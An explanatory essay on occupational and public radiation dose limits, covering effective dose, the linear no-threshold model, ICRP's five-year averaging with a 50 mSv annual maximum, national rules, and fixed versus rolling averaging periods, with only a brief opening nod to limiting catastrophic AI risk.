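# Multi-year averages, rolling limits and lifetime caps: radiation doses, air emissions and catastrophic AI risk

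## Doses, emissions and the limits placed on them

Ionising radiation carries enough energy to damage living cells, and the damage can lead to cancer years later. Governments therefore limit the dose a person may receive from regulated activities, such as running a nuclear reactor. They also limit what factories and power stations may release into the air. In both fields, the rules tend to combine a limit for a single year with a limit on the average or running total over a longer period, and sometimes a cap for a whole working life.

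Advanced AI raises a similar problem, because a developer may run a small chance of catastrophe this year and another next year. A limit on that chance may also need more than one period.

### How a dose is measured

Most countries base their radiation rules on the advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists. The ICRP's main measure is effective dose, a person's whole-body radiation exposure weighted by cancer risk. *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation on the ICRP's behalf.

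It starts from absorbed dose, the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of an organ. The unit is the gray, one joule per kilogram. Some kinds of radiation do more harm per joule than others, so a first weight converts absorbed dose into equivalent dose, in sieverts. A second weight reflects each organ's share of the total harm from cancer and heritable disease. Effective dose is the sum over all organs:

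$$E = \sum_T w_T \sum_R w_R\, D_{T,R}$$

Here $D_{T,R}$ is the absorbed dose to organ $T$ from radiation of type $R$, and the two $w$ terms are the weights. With a weight of 20 for alpha particles and 0.12 for the lungs, one milligray of alpha radiation to the lungs alone gives a weighted lung dose of 20 millisieverts (mSv) and an effective dose of 2.4 mSv.

American rules use an older unit, the rem, which equals 10 mSv. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits workers to 5 rem, or 50 mSv, a year.

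The UK government's *Ionising radiation* (2011) puts a chest X-ray at 0.014 mSv, a transatlantic flight at 0.08 mSv and a CT scan of the chest at 6.6 mSv. American agencies often give 0.1 mSv for a chest X-ray, partly because they count two images as one examination, as Cronkite News' *Exposed* explains. Natural sources give the average person about 3.0 mSv a year, according to the United Nations estimate in ARPANSA's *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026). The earlier estimate was 2.4 mSv, and it rose because of better data and methods rather than more radiation. When received in a short time, 1,000 mSv causes nausea and a fall in white blood cells, and 5,000 mSv kills about half of the people exposed to it, within a month.

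### Two kinds of harm

Stochastic effects are harms, chiefly cancer, that become more likely but not more severe as the dose rises. Tissue reactions, such as skin burns, occur only above a threshold dose, because the radiation has to kill or disable enough cells before the tissue fails, and they worsen as the dose rises. No such reaction occurs below an absorbed dose of 100 milligrays, and most thresholds are much higher, according to *Effects of Exposure* in ICRPaedia, ICRP's online encyclopedia.

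The line between tissue reactions and stochastic effects is less sharp than the definitions suggest. ICRP defines a threshold as the dose at which 1% of people show the reaction, so a few people may react at lower doses. ICRP gives the lens of the eye a nominal threshold of 500 milligrays for cataracts, but the NRC notes that some research suggests cataracts are a stochastic effect with no threshold.

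Tissue reactions and cancer need separate limits, because a dose large enough to burn a hand may barely raise the effective dose, in which skin has a small weight. ICRP therefore limits the dose to the skin, the hands and feet, and the lens of the eye to prevent tissue reactions, and limits the effective dose to reduce the risk of cancer, as ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* explains.

### Why doses from different years can be added

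A sum of doses is only useful if it tracks something that matters. For cancer, the link is the linear no-threshold model: the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. If a dose $D$ adds a risk $kD$, then

$$kD_1 + kD_2 + \dots + kD_n = k(D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_n)$$

and the total dose is all that anyone needs to know. ICRPaedia supplies a value for $k$: an extra 200 mSv raises a person's risk of fatal cancer from about 25% to about 26%. On this model, ten years at 20 mSv and one year at 200 mSv carry the same extra percentage point.

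Ten yearly doses of 20 mSv would not carry the same risk as a single 200 mSv dose if risk followed a different curve. If risk rose with the square of each year's dose, the ten doses would carry a tenth of the risk of the single dose, even though no dose would be entirely safe. If the body fully repaired any yearly dose below 50 mSv, the ten doses would carry no risk. Adding doses works because the line is straight, more than because it has no threshold.

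According to Harrison and colleagues, the sum also assumes that a dose spread over months does the same harm as an equal dose received at once, at least at low levels, and that a dose from material inside the body counts the same as one from outside.

Data on survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan support the straight line down to about 100 mSv, with the risk of solid cancers rising in proportion to dose. Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect. The NRC notes that about 20% of Americans can expect to die of solid cancers whatever their exposure, so a handful of extra deaths would not be noticeable. It also cites the conclusion of a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies that a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv.

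In 2021 the NRC denied three petitions to abandon the linear no-threshold model. The petitioners argued that small doses of radiation are beneficial, but none of the authoritative scientific advisory bodies supported that idea as a basis for regulation. The agency has since criticized how the model works in practice, but in 2026 it still found no alternative ready for use in regulation.

Adding up a worker's yearly doses is therefore well supported by evidence at higher doses, but is a cautious convention at lower ones. The sum is only a rough forecast of that worker's risk, and works much better for comparing their record with a limit. Harrison and colleagues call effective dose "an approximate indicator of possible risk", because the real risk varies with age at exposure, sex and population. They also advise against multiplying minute doses by huge populations to estimate the number of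 cancers.

### Committed dose

Radioactive material that a person inhales or swallows can keep irradiating the body for decades. Committed dose is the dose this material will deliver over later years, and regulators count all of it in the year of intake. The calculation covers 50 years for adults and the years up to age 70 for children. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, assessors multiply the estimated intake of each radioactive substance by a published dose coefficient.

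Suppose a worker breathes in 1,000 becquerels of plutonium-239 (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Plutonium lodges in the bones and liver and leaves them very slowly. With a dose coefficient of 0.03 mSv per becquerel, a round number for illustration, the committed dose, which is the total over 50 years, is 30 mSv. If the worker also receives 4 mSv from sources outside the body, the worker's recorded dose for the year is 34 mSv. If the plutonium delivered its dose evenly over the 50 years, the body would receive only 0.6 mSv from it in that first year.

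This overstates the dose received in the year of intake, and Harrison and colleagues acknowledge the element of caution for long-lived materials. The difference is slight for the many other substances that deliver most or all of their dose within a year. But once the plutonium is in the body, the employer can do little about the dose still to come, so the method usefully records the whole dose in the year when better ventilation or a mask could have prevented it.

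### Peak, rate and total

A limit on a quantity that builds up over time can cap the peak in a short period, the rate over a longer period, or the total. Suppose a worker in a ten-year job has a limit of each kind: 50 mSv in any one year, 100 mSv over the latest five years, and 180 mSv over the whole job. The first two are based on ICRP's advice for workers, an average of 20 mSv a year over five years with no year above 50. The third limit and the doses below are invented.

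| Year | Dose (mSv) | Latest five years (mSv) | Running total (mSv) | Ceiling exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | none |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | none |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 75 | none |
| 4 | 20 | 95 | 95 | none |
| 5 | 15 | 110 | 110 | five-year |
| 6 | 2 | 87 | 112 | none |
| 7 | 2 | 64 | 114 | none |
| 8 | 55 | 94 | 169 | one-year |
| 9 | 10 | 84 | 179 | none |
| 10 | 10 | 79 | 189 | whole-job |

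In year 5 the worker exceeds the five-year limit, although no annual dose has been above 25 mSv. In year 8 the worker exceeds the single-year limit but stays within the five-year limit because doses in the preceding years were low. In year 10 the worker is within both limits, but the total dose over the whole job now exceeds the limit for the job.

Under the linear no-threshold model, the worker's added cancer risk depends only on the total dose of 189 mSv, regardless of the order of the years, and is a little under one percentage point. On that basis, there is no obvious reason to limit anything beyond the total.

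One reason to add a five-year ceiling is that a total alone doesn't restrict early doses. With only the 180 mSv ceiling, the worker could receive all of it in the first month, which is above the level where tissue reactions become conceivable. Nor does a total show when someone is using it up too fast. The five-year ceiling reveals the heavy start in year 5, when half the job remains and the employer can still reassign the work.

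According to the Health Physics Society's *What is the basis for the ICRP limit*, the ICRP first judged what dose would be tolerable over a working lifetime, then converted that into a yearly average, and allowed a higher maximum in any single year for flexibility. On that account, the single-year maximum serves as much to let a year's dose exceed the average as to cap it.

### The duty below the limit

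A dose limit is the legal maximum dose that one person may receive from regulated activities over a stated period. If even small doses carry some cancer risk, a worker who receives 19 mSv under a limit of 20 mSv is still at risk, and a cheap lead screen that cuts the dose to 5 mSv is worth having. Radiation protection therefore adds a duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) reports that the NRC proposed in 2026 to drop ALARA from its rules while keeping the limits.

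When the NRC denied the three petitions in 2021, it explained that compliance with ALARA depends on whether a plant has taken reasonable measures to track exposures and, where necessary, reduce them. A plant need not reach the lowest dose physically possible. Assessing compliance therefore requires a judgement about cost and effort, whereas anyone with a dose record can check whether a limit has been met. For tissue reactions, a limit can provide nearly all the protection needed, since a dose safely below the threshold should cause no reaction.

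Actual doses are mostly far below the limits. Exposed workers worldwide averaged about 1.2 mSv a year in 2010–2014, according to the UN Information Service, and the UK's nuclear power station workers averaged 0.18 mSv in 2010. ALARA probably explains part of the gap, but we can't tell how much from these averages. Many jobs involve little radiation anyway, and employers have reason to avoid high-dose areas even without ALARA, because access controls and extra surveys make work there slow and expensive.

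### Limits on persons and limits on sources

An emission permit from a regulator allows a particular plant to release named pollutants up to stated amounts, such as a set number of tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. The limit applies to the source, so the plant must meet it no matter who lives downwind. The regulator may consider both the plant's actual emissions and its potential to emit, which is the most it could release under its design and enforceable permit conditions.

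A dose limit applies to the sum of a person's doses from regulated activities, so a welder who works at one reactor in the spring and another in the autumn has one yearly total. According to ICRPaedia, this sum excludes natural background radiation and the doses that patients receive in medical care. The welder's chest CT scan does not count, although its 6.6 mSv may exceed the total dose from both reactors.

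Complying with an emissions permit does not guarantee that people's doses stay within the recommended limit, and exceeding a permit does not mean that anyone's dose is too high. Three nuclear plants near a village might each have a permit for releases that give the nearest resident up to 0.5 mSv a year. If each plant delivers 0.4 mSv a year to the same house, all three comply, but the people living there receive 1.2 mSv, above the 1 mSv a year that ICRP recommends as the limit for the public. A remote plant may exceed its permit without taking anyone near a dose limit.

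This is why ICRP recommends controls on each source alongside the public dose limit, as the Health Physics Society notes. A plant can also measure its own emissions but not the exposure of people living nearby to every other plant, so someone who can see all the sources has to divide the 1 mSv limit among them.

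## The five-year average with a single-year maximum

For people who work with radiation, ICRP recommends an effective dose of no more than 20 mSv a year, averaged over defined periods of five years, with no single year above 50 mSv. The five-year total is therefore limited to 100 mSv. A worker may receive 45 mSv in one year and 10 mSv in each of the other four. But 25 mSv every year would exceed the limit on the average, because it adds up to 125 mSv, and 55 mSv in one year would exceed the single-year maximum even if the worker received nothing in the other four.

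ICRP adopted both numbers in 1990 to replace a flat limit of 50 mSv a year. Neither is a threshold between safe and dangerous doses.

### The flat limit of 50 mSv

ICRP cut its annual limit for workers by a factor of about three between 1934 and 1950, and by about three again, to 50 mSv, by 1958. ICRP's *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1977), known as Publication 26, kept 50 mSv as the annual limit, with no multi-year average, and gave a new argument for it.

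The argument was that radiation work should be no deadlier than work in industries with a good safety record, meaning those where at most one worker in 10,000 dies from the job each year. Large groups of workers under the 50 mSv limit averaged about 5 mSv a year. At the cancer risk ICRP then assumed, this made the average radiation worker about as safe as the average worker in those industries.

The comparison relied on most doses being far below the limit. ICRP noted that annual doses in large groups usually followed a log-normal distribution, in which most people receive little and a few receive much more. If the average is 5 mSv and one worker in 1,000 receives more than 50 mSv, about 2% receive more than 20 mSv in the year. If employers instead planned the work so that many people came close to 50 mSv, the average risk could rise several times over without anyone exceeding the limit.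 ICRP recognized this and said that such planning would need a careful cost-benefit analysis to justify it.

By 1990 ICRP had abandoned the comparison. *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991), known as Publication 60, lists several faults in it. Industrial safety standards vary between countries and change over time, and there is little reason to think that society wants the same level of safety in every industry. The death rates were averages for whole industries, whereas a dose limit protects an individual. The comparison also left out non-fatal injuries and illnesses. Including them would have loosened the limit, because other industries have many more of them than radiation work.

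Estimates of the cancer risk had also risen. On the data available in 1977, a worker who received 50 mSv a year for 40 years had an estimated 2.9% chance of dying from the radiation. The 1990 estimate for 50 mSv a year over 47 years was 8.6%. The seven extra years explain only a small part of the difference.

### How ICRP arrived at one sievert

ICRP's new method began with a worker who receives the same dose every year from age 18 to 65, a career of 47 years. ICRP calculated how each of four candidate annual doses would affect that worker. One sievert (Sv) is 1,000 mSv.

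| Dose each year (mSv) | Dose over 47 years (Sv) | Chance of dying from the radiation | Combined harm | Average loss of life expectancy (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 2.5% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 3.6% | 5% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 5.3% | 7.5% | 0.7 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 8.6% | 12% | 1.1 |

The combined harm includes non-fatal cancers and hereditary disease, weighted by severity, as well as deaths. The last column averages the lost years over all workers at that dose, including the large majority whom the radiation does not kill. Those it does kill lose about 13 years each, whatever the annual dose, so a 3.6% chance of such a death gives an average loss of about half a year. Most of these deaths would come late in life, with a peak at about age 78 in the model that best fitted the data.

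The chance of death rises slightly less than proportionally with dose. Five times the dose raises it from 1.8% to 8.6%, whereas strict proportion would give 9%. The linear no-threshold model still holds for the extra risk at each age, but the total falls short because someone whom radiation kills at 70 is no longer at risk at 75.

ICRP then had to decide which row represented too much exposure. It sorted exposures into "unacceptable", "tolerable" and "acceptable". A tolerable exposure is unwelcome but reasonable to put up with, and an acceptable one needs no further improvement. A dose limit belongs on the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable, and ICRP called the choice of that boundary inevitably subjective.

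ICRP found 50 mSv a year "probably too high". Many people would consider it excessive for a job to carry a more than 8% chance of eventually killing the worker and to shorten life by more than a year on average, particularly in occupations new enough to be setting an example. ICRP concluded that the limit should keep the dose over a full working life to no more than about 1 Sv, received fairly evenly from year to year, and that workers should rarely come near that total.

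These are reasons for rejecting 50 mSv, but they don't explain why ICRP chose 20 mSv rather than 30 mSv. A benchmark that ICRP discusses in an annex comes close to distinguishing them. In 1983, a study group of Britain's Royal Society concluded that a 1 in 100 annual risk of death from work was unacceptable, but that a 1 in 1,000 risk was not totally unacceptable if the worker knew of it, gained something from the job and was assured that everything reasonable had been done to reduce it. Dividing the lifetime risks in the table by 47 gives about 1 in 1,300 a year at 20 mSv and about 1 in 890 a year at 30 mSv. This makes 20 mSv the highest candidate with an annual risk below 1 in 1,000.

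This can't be the whole explanation, because ICRP treated the annual chance of death as only one of several factors. A cancer death at 78 also takes away fewer years of life than a fatal fall from scaffolding at 30. Another committee could have chosen 30 mSv from the same table without making an arithmetic error.

One sievert spread over 47 years is about 21 mSv a year, which rounds to 20 mSv. A worker who received exactly 20 mSv every year would accumulate 940 mSv.

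*The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (ICRP Publication 103) kept the limits. The estimated harm per sievert had fallen slightly since 1990, partly because the estimate for hereditary disease was lower, but ICRP judged that the change had no practical significance. It also wanted to keep its advice stable, since most countries had based their regulations on the 1990 version.

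### Why the period is five years

If cancer risk depends only on the total dose, the derivation most directly supports a limit of 1 Sv over a whole career. ICRP considered a lifetime limit and rejected it, partly because it would be difficult to apply to people who do radiation work for only part of their careers.

ICRP's broader objection applies to any long averaging period. An employer may let a worker's dose build up quickly at the start, expecting lower doses in later years that may never come. A long period also makes it tempting to manage high doses by rotating staff instead of designing the plant to keep doses low.

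A period of one year avoids both problems, but ICRP found its own one-year rule very inflexible. A worker who had received 2 mSv a year for a decade still had the same limit in the year of a difficult repair. This inflexibility would have mattered much more with a limit of 20 mSv instead of 50 mSv, because in the log-normal example above, about 20 workers in 1,000 exceed 20 mSv in a year, compared with one in 1,000 who exceeds 50 mSv.

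ICRP chose five years as a compromise that it believed would limit the problems of a long averaging period and still give employers enough flexibility. It offered no calculation showing that five years was better than four or six, and there probably isn't one, because the cancer risk from 100 mSv hardly depends on whether the worker receives it over four years or six. The choice is a judgment about how far ahead an employer can be trusted to plan. For workers on short contracts, ICRP suggested that regulators might limit the averaging period to the length of the contract, so that one employer could not use up five years' allowance in a single summer and leave the next employer with none.

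Employers also cannot use the average to plan for a year of 50 mSv. When designers compare ways of doing a job, they use a dose constraint, which is a ceiling on the dose a worker can expect from a given source. ICRP stated that this constraint should not exceed 20 mSv in a year. A worker's dose should therefore exceed 20 mSv in a year only because of something unexpected, or because the doses from several jobs, each within its constraint, added up.

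### What the 50 mSv maximum adds

The single-year maximum does little to prevent cancer, because the risk depends almost entirely on the total dose. Age matters slightly, since a younger worker has more years ahead in which a cancer can appear. But a worker who receives 50 mSv in each of the first two years, instead of 20 mSv in each of five, receives the dose only about a year and a half earlier on average, which is trivial in a career of 47 years.

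Tissue reactions are a better reason for the maximum, though not a strong one. A dose of 100 mSv from gamma rays spread evenly through the body only just reaches the level below which no tissue reactions occur. Uneven doses are more of a concern. If only the lungs are irradiated, their weighting factor of 0.12 means that they can receive a weighted dose of about 830 mSv before the effective dose reaches 100 mSv. The 50 mSv maximum halves the dose the lungs can receive in a single year. ICRP considered the limits on effective dose sufficient to prevent reactions in almost all tissues, except those that have their own limits.

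The single-year maximum does more to control the employer. Without it, a worker could receive the whole five-year allowance in one month without exceeding any limit. The maximum makes the allowance last at least two years, and a dose of 55 mSv in one year is a breach as soon as it is recorded. ICRP advised that exceeding a limit should lead to a thorough examination of the plant's design and operation, usually by the regulator, rather than to restrictions or penalties for the worker. Such an examination is far more useful soon after the event than at the end of five years.

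The single-year maximum of 50 mSv was the existing annual limit, which ICRP kept rather than deriving a new figure. The reform was meant to tighten the rules, but a five-year total on its own would have let a worker legally receive 100 mSv in one year, double the existing limit.

### The lens of the eye

In 1990 ICRP set a flat annual limit of 150 mSv for the lens of the eye to prevent cataracts. It kept that limit in 2007 but noted that a task group was reviewing it. Researchers had begun to report effects on the lens at much lower doses than before. ICRP later replaced the flat limit with the design it uses for effective dose, an average of 20 mSv a year over five years with no year above 50 mSv. This cut the permitted long-run dose by a factor of 7.5. ICRPaedia lists the new limit as the current one for workers.

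The design works less well for the lens of the eye than for cancer. For X-rays, the nominal cataract threshold of 500 milligrays corresponds to 500 mSv. A cardiologist whose eyes received 20 mSv every year would reach that total after 25 years without exceeding the five-year average or the single-year maximum. If damage to the lens builds up over decades without repair, a five-year average delays a worker from reaching the threshold but does not prevent it. The problem is smaller if the lens repairs some of the damage, or if few people stay near the limit for that long.

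### The public

The limit for members of the public is 1 mSv in a year. In special circumstances ICRP allows a higher dose in a single year, provided that the average over five years does not exceed 1 mSv a year. It sets no separate single-year maximum, but the average implies a maximum of 5 mSv, which would require a dose of zero in the other four years.

To choose the figure, ICRP first tried the method it had used for workers, calculating the effects of 1 to 5 mSv a year over a lifetime. It found it much harder than for workers to say where the effects became unacceptable, so it also looked at natural radiation. Excluding radon, a radioactive gas that varies greatly from house to house, natural sources gave people about 1 mSv a year, and at least twice that at high altitudes and in some geological areas. People do not regard living in those places as an unacceptable risk. An extra 1 mSv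 a year is therefore comparable to a difference that many people accept without thinking, although ICRP recognised that natural radiation may not be harmless.

The earlier public limit had also allowed higher doses in some years, but it applied to the average over a whole lifetime. ICRP still considered lifetime averaging sound in principle, since the harm depends on the dose accumulated over many years, but decided that it gave too much flexibility. A factory that overexposed its neighbours one year could have argued that lower doses over the next 60 years would bring the average down.

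The five-year average is part of the ordinary limit for workers, but an exception to the annual limit for the public. This difference seems reasonable because most members of the public carry no dosimeter, and nobody keeps a five-year record of their doses.

### National versions

Governments have adopted ICRP's numbers in different ways. The table gives the limits on effective dose for adult workers.

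| Jurisdiction | Ordinary limit for one year (mSv) | Limit over five years (mSv) | Highest dose possible in one year (mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRP's advice | none below the maximum | 100 | 50 |
| European Union | 20 | 100, where a higher year is authorised | 50, with authorisation |
| United Kingdom | 20 | 100, where the employer uses the alternative limit | 50, under the alternative limit |
| Canada | none below the maximum | 100 | 50 |
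| Japan | none below the maximum | 100 | 50 |
| India | none below the maximum | 100 | 30 |
| United States | 50 | none | 50 |

Canada and Japan follow ICRP's design closely. India sets a lower single-year maximum, so a worker there needs at least four years to use up the five-year allowance, instead of two.

The European Union allows five-year averaging only as an exception. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) sets a limit of 20 mSv in any single year. A national authority may authorise up to 50 mSv in a year in special circumstances, or for situations named in national law, as long as the average over any five consecutive years, including the high one, stays within 20 mSv a year. A dose of 35 mSv in one year therefore needs permission in France, while in Canada it is within the ordinary limits if the five-year total allows it.

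British law also sets an ordinary limit of 20 mSv in a calendar year. Ionactive's *IRR17 (12)*, a guide from a British radiation safety consultancy, explains that an employer who can show that this limit is impracticable may instead apply a limit of 100 mSv over five consecutive years, with no more than 50 mSv in any calendar year. The employer must consult the affected workers and a radiation protection adviser, seek approval from the safety regulator, and record the reasons. It must also investigate any suspected dose above 20 mSv in a calendar year and notify the regulator. Given these conditions, few employers are likely to choose the five-year limit merely for convenience.

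The United States never adopted the five-year average. It had just finished a long revision of its own rules when ICRP published the 1990 recommendations, and did not want to start again, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019). By 2009 American officials were studying whether adopting ICRP's 2007 recommendations would be worth the cost, and the NRC has since considered its own five-year total.

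An American worker may therefore legally receive 250 mSv in five years, two and a half times ICRP's limit. Over 47 years the total could reach 2.4 Sv, the dose listed in the bottom row of ICRP's table with an 8.6% chance of death. The legal limits differ much more than actual doses do, because almost no one receives the maximum dose every year for an entire career.

### How close workers come to the limits

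Someone who received the worldwide average of about 1.2 mSv a year for 47 years would accumulate about 56 mSv. By ICRP's 1990 estimates, that dose would add about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of dying from cancer, compared with 3.6 points at the limit.

In Britain, most people who work with radiation receive less than 1 mSv a year, and long-haul aircrew receive about 3 mSv, according to Ionactive, a radiation safety consultancy. It reports that employees at 98% of its more than 100 clients stay below 1 mSv a year. For most clients it sets a ceiling of 1 mSv a year, one-twentieth of the legal limit. These rough figures come from one firm, whose clients have chosen to pay for safety advice, but they agree with the low official averages.

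Averages can hide a small group with high doses. In the earlier example, doses averaged 5 mSv and one worker in 50 exceeded 20 mSv in a year. If doses today had the same spread around their average of 1.2 mSv, about one worker in 9,000 would exceed 20 mSv. The true share could easily be several times higher or lower, because a worldwide average combines dental assistants, who receive almost no dose, with people who inspect and repair reactors.

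The limits matter most to people in jobs of the second kind. ICRP singles out contractors who maintain nuclear power plants, and industrial radiographers, who use intense sources to look for cracks in metal. They move from site to site, and several employers may share responsibility for them. A worker's total dose may climb even if each site keeps its own doses low, so someone has to pass on the record of earlier doses. Averages for the whole workforce are very little help in judging how well this is done.

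### Flexibility or a plain 20 mSv

A plain limit of 20 mSv a year would permit 100 mSv in five years, as the average does. The two rules therefore allow the same long-term cancer risk for a worker who is always at the limit, but they differ for workers whose doses vary. Someone who receives 5 mSv a year for four years may receive up to 50 mSv in the fifth under ICRP's rule, for a total of 70 mSv, but only 20 mSv under the plain limit, for a total of 40 mSv.

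Whether the plain limit prevents any cancers depends on what happens to the work. Suppose a repair inside a reactor would expose a specialist to 35 mSv. Under a plain limit, the employer can give 20 mSv of the work to the specialist and 15 mSv to a colleague. If the handover adds 3 mSv by keeping both of them in the radiation area for longer, the total dose rises to 38 mSv. Under the linear no-threshold model, the expected number of cancers then rises slightly, although the risk is shared more fairly between the two people.

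The employer might instead respond by putting up a lead screen or using a remote-controlled tool, so that the job gives a dose of 10 mSv. The plain limit would then have reduced exposure, whereas a flexible limit would have let the employer avoid the expense. ICRP had this in mind when it warned that long periods shift attention away from design. Flexibility is therefore easier to defend for rare, awkward jobs that nobody can redesign in time than for work that recurs every year.

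ICRP's dose limits do not apply to informed volunteers who are saving lives or trying to prevent a catastrophe, so emergencies are not a good argument for flexibility. Recovery work afterwards falls under the normal limits.

The average also has a disadvantage for workers. Someone who receives 50 mSv in the first year and 45 mSv in the second has only 5 mSv left for the next three years. The employer must find that person other work, and a contractor with none to offer may not renew the contract. A plain annual limit also restricts a worker after a high dose, but only until the end of the year.

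The case for flexibility was fairly strong in 1990. Employers were running plants built under a limit of 50 mSv, and ICRP accepted that regulators might need higher temporary limits while old equipment remained in use. Average doses are now close to 1 mSv, so most employers could easily meet a plain annual limit of 20 mSv. The European and British rules suit this situation better than an automatic average does, because they keep the higher limit for the few jobs that need it and require the employer to explain why the work cannot be done at a lower dose.

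## Fixed blocks and rolling windows

A limit of 100 mSv in five years has to specify which five years to count. They can be a fixed block with set start and end dates, such as 1 January 2021 to 31 December 2025, and the count returns to zero when the block ends. They can also be a rolling window, which always covers the latest five years. Each new year replaces the oldest one, so the count never resets all at once.

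Let $d_t$ be a worker's dose in year $t$, with year 1 as the first year of a block. Fixed blocks require

$$d_{5k+1} + d_{5k+2} + \dots + d_{5k+5} \le 100 \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

whereas a rolling window requires

$$d_s + d_{s+1} + \dots + d_{s+4} \le 100 \quad \text{for every year } s.$$

Ten years contain two fixed five-year blocks but six rolling five-year windows, and both blocks are among the six. A worker who stays within the rolling limit therefore also stays within the fixed one. The reverse doesn't hold, because high doses can fall on both sides of the date when the count restarts.

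### Four high years across a boundary

A worker could receive 50 mSv, the single-year maximum, in each of the last two years of one block and the first two years of the next.

| Year | Block | Dose (mSv) | Total in the block so far (mSv) | Latest five years (mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | A | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | B | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| 7 | B | 50 | 100 | 200 |
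| 8 | B | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 9 | B | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| 10 | B | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Both blocks total exactly 100 mSv and no year exceeds 50 mSv, so fixed blocks permit these doses. But the worker has received 200 mSv in four years, double what a rolling limit allows. Under a rolling limit, any dose in years 6 to 8 would have been a breach.

The worker could receive the 200 mSv even faster if the single-year maximum applies to calendar years, because a calendar year is itself a fixed block. Receiving 50 mSv on the last day of year 4, 50 mSv in each of years 5 and 6, and 50 mSv on the first day of year 7 would take only two years and two days.

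A rolling window that moves forward one calendar year at a time still has a smaller gap of this kind. A worker could receive 50 mSv on 31 December, 50 mSv the next day, and 50 mSv exactly four years after that. Any five consecutive calendar years would total 100 mSv or less, but the worker would have received 150 mSv in four years and two days. A window that moves forward every month or every day closes most of this gap.

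Cancer risk depends almost entirely on the total dose, so the main weakness of a fixed block is that it controls employers poorly. A five-year limit is supposed to reveal when an employer is using up the dose allowance too fast, but in this example it fails to do so during the four worst years. Fixed blocks also give the employer a reason to exploit the boundary, since any unused allowance expires on a known date. A manager could schedule half of a long, high-dose repair before that date and half after it, with the same crew.

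### Over a whole career

The boundary makes much less difference to the total over a working life. For a rolling window of $W$ years with a cap of $C$, the most that a worker can receive in $N$ years is

$$\text{total} \le C \times \left\lceil \frac{N}{W} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. To see why, cut the career into consecutive five-year stretches from the first day, with a shorter stretch at the end if necessary. Each stretch lies within some five-year window, so none can contain more than 100 mSv. A career of 49 years has nine full stretches and one of four years, which gives a ceiling of 1,000 mSv. A worker can actually reach it by receiving 50 mSv in each of two years, nothing for three, and so on, because any five consecutive years then include exactly two high ones.

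A career can start partway through a fixed block. A worker might start two years before the end of one block, work through nine whole blocks and leave two years into the next. Those 49 years touch eleven blocks, so the worker can receive 100 mSv in each two-year fragment and 900 mSv over the nine whole blocks, for a total of 1,100 mSv.

The table gives the worst case for different spans of whole calendar years, with a limit of 50 mSv in each year.

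| Years | Fixed blocks (mSv) | Rolling window (mSv) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 300 | 200 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 500 | 400 | 1.25 |
| 47 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 49 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1.1 |

Fixed blocks never allow more than 100 mSv extra compared with rolling windows, however long the career. For the 47-year career that ICRP assumed, they allow nothing extra, because the partial blocks at the start and end of the career are too short to allow another 100 mSv. By ICRP's 1990 estimates, an extra 100 mSv adds a little under 0.4 percentage points to the lifetime risk of death.

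The choice between fixed blocks and rolling windows therefore matters far more for short bursts than for the lifetime total. Bursts are also the more realistic worry, because a single long repair that spans a block boundary can cause one, whereas a very high lifetime total takes decades at the legal maximum.

### Who uses which

The European Union uses a rolling window, in which the five-year average must hold over "any five consecutive years". It uses the same wording for the lens of the eye, for which member states may choose a limit of either 20 mSv in a single year or 100 mSv in any five consecutive years. India also counts consecutive years. France applies its ordinary limit of 20 mSv to any twelve consecutive months, so 20 mSv in December and 20 mSv the following January would together breach it, although each dose would be within a calendar-year limit.

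Britain's alternative limit also covers any five consecutive years. According to Ionactive, an employer who adopts it must review at least every five years whether it is still appropriate, and faces restrictions on moving an employee back to the annual limit. Without such restrictions, the employer could avoid the five-year limit by switching back to the annual one. A worker who had received 50 mSv one year and 40 mSv the next could receive only 10 mSv over the following three years under the five-year limit, but 60 mSv under the annual limit of 20 mSv.

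Canada uses fixed blocks. The Government of Canada's *Radiation Protection Regulations* (2000) define a "five-year dosimetry period" as the five calendar years starting on 1 January of the year after the rules took effect, and every five calendar years after that. A transitional clause, preserved in the *Radiation Protection Regulations* (2006), ends the start-up period on 31 December 2000. The first block therefore ran from 2001 to 2005, and the latest reset was on 1 January 2026. A Canadian worker who received 50 mSv in each of 2024 and 2025 may legally receive another 50 mSv in each of 2026 and 2027.

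Under the Canadian rules, nothing carries over from one five-year block to the next, but the rules do allow for periods of irregular length. During the start-up period, the annual limit shrank in proportion to the number of days, so half a year would have had a limit of 25 mSv. Employers may also lengthen or shorten a dosimetry period by up to two weeks so that it ends when workers hand in their dosimeters.

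Japan also uses fixed blocks, which run from April to March like its fiscal year.

ICRP's advice allows either fixed blocks or rolling windows. Its 1990 recommendations left regulators to define the five-year period and suggested "discrete 5-year calendar periods" as an example. *Expert Meeting on the Long-term Healthcare etc. of Workers* (2015), from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW), reproduces the passage. In 2007 ICRP again referred to averages over "defined" periods. Canada and Japan use the fixed periods that ICRP gave as an example, while the European Union chose a stricter rule.

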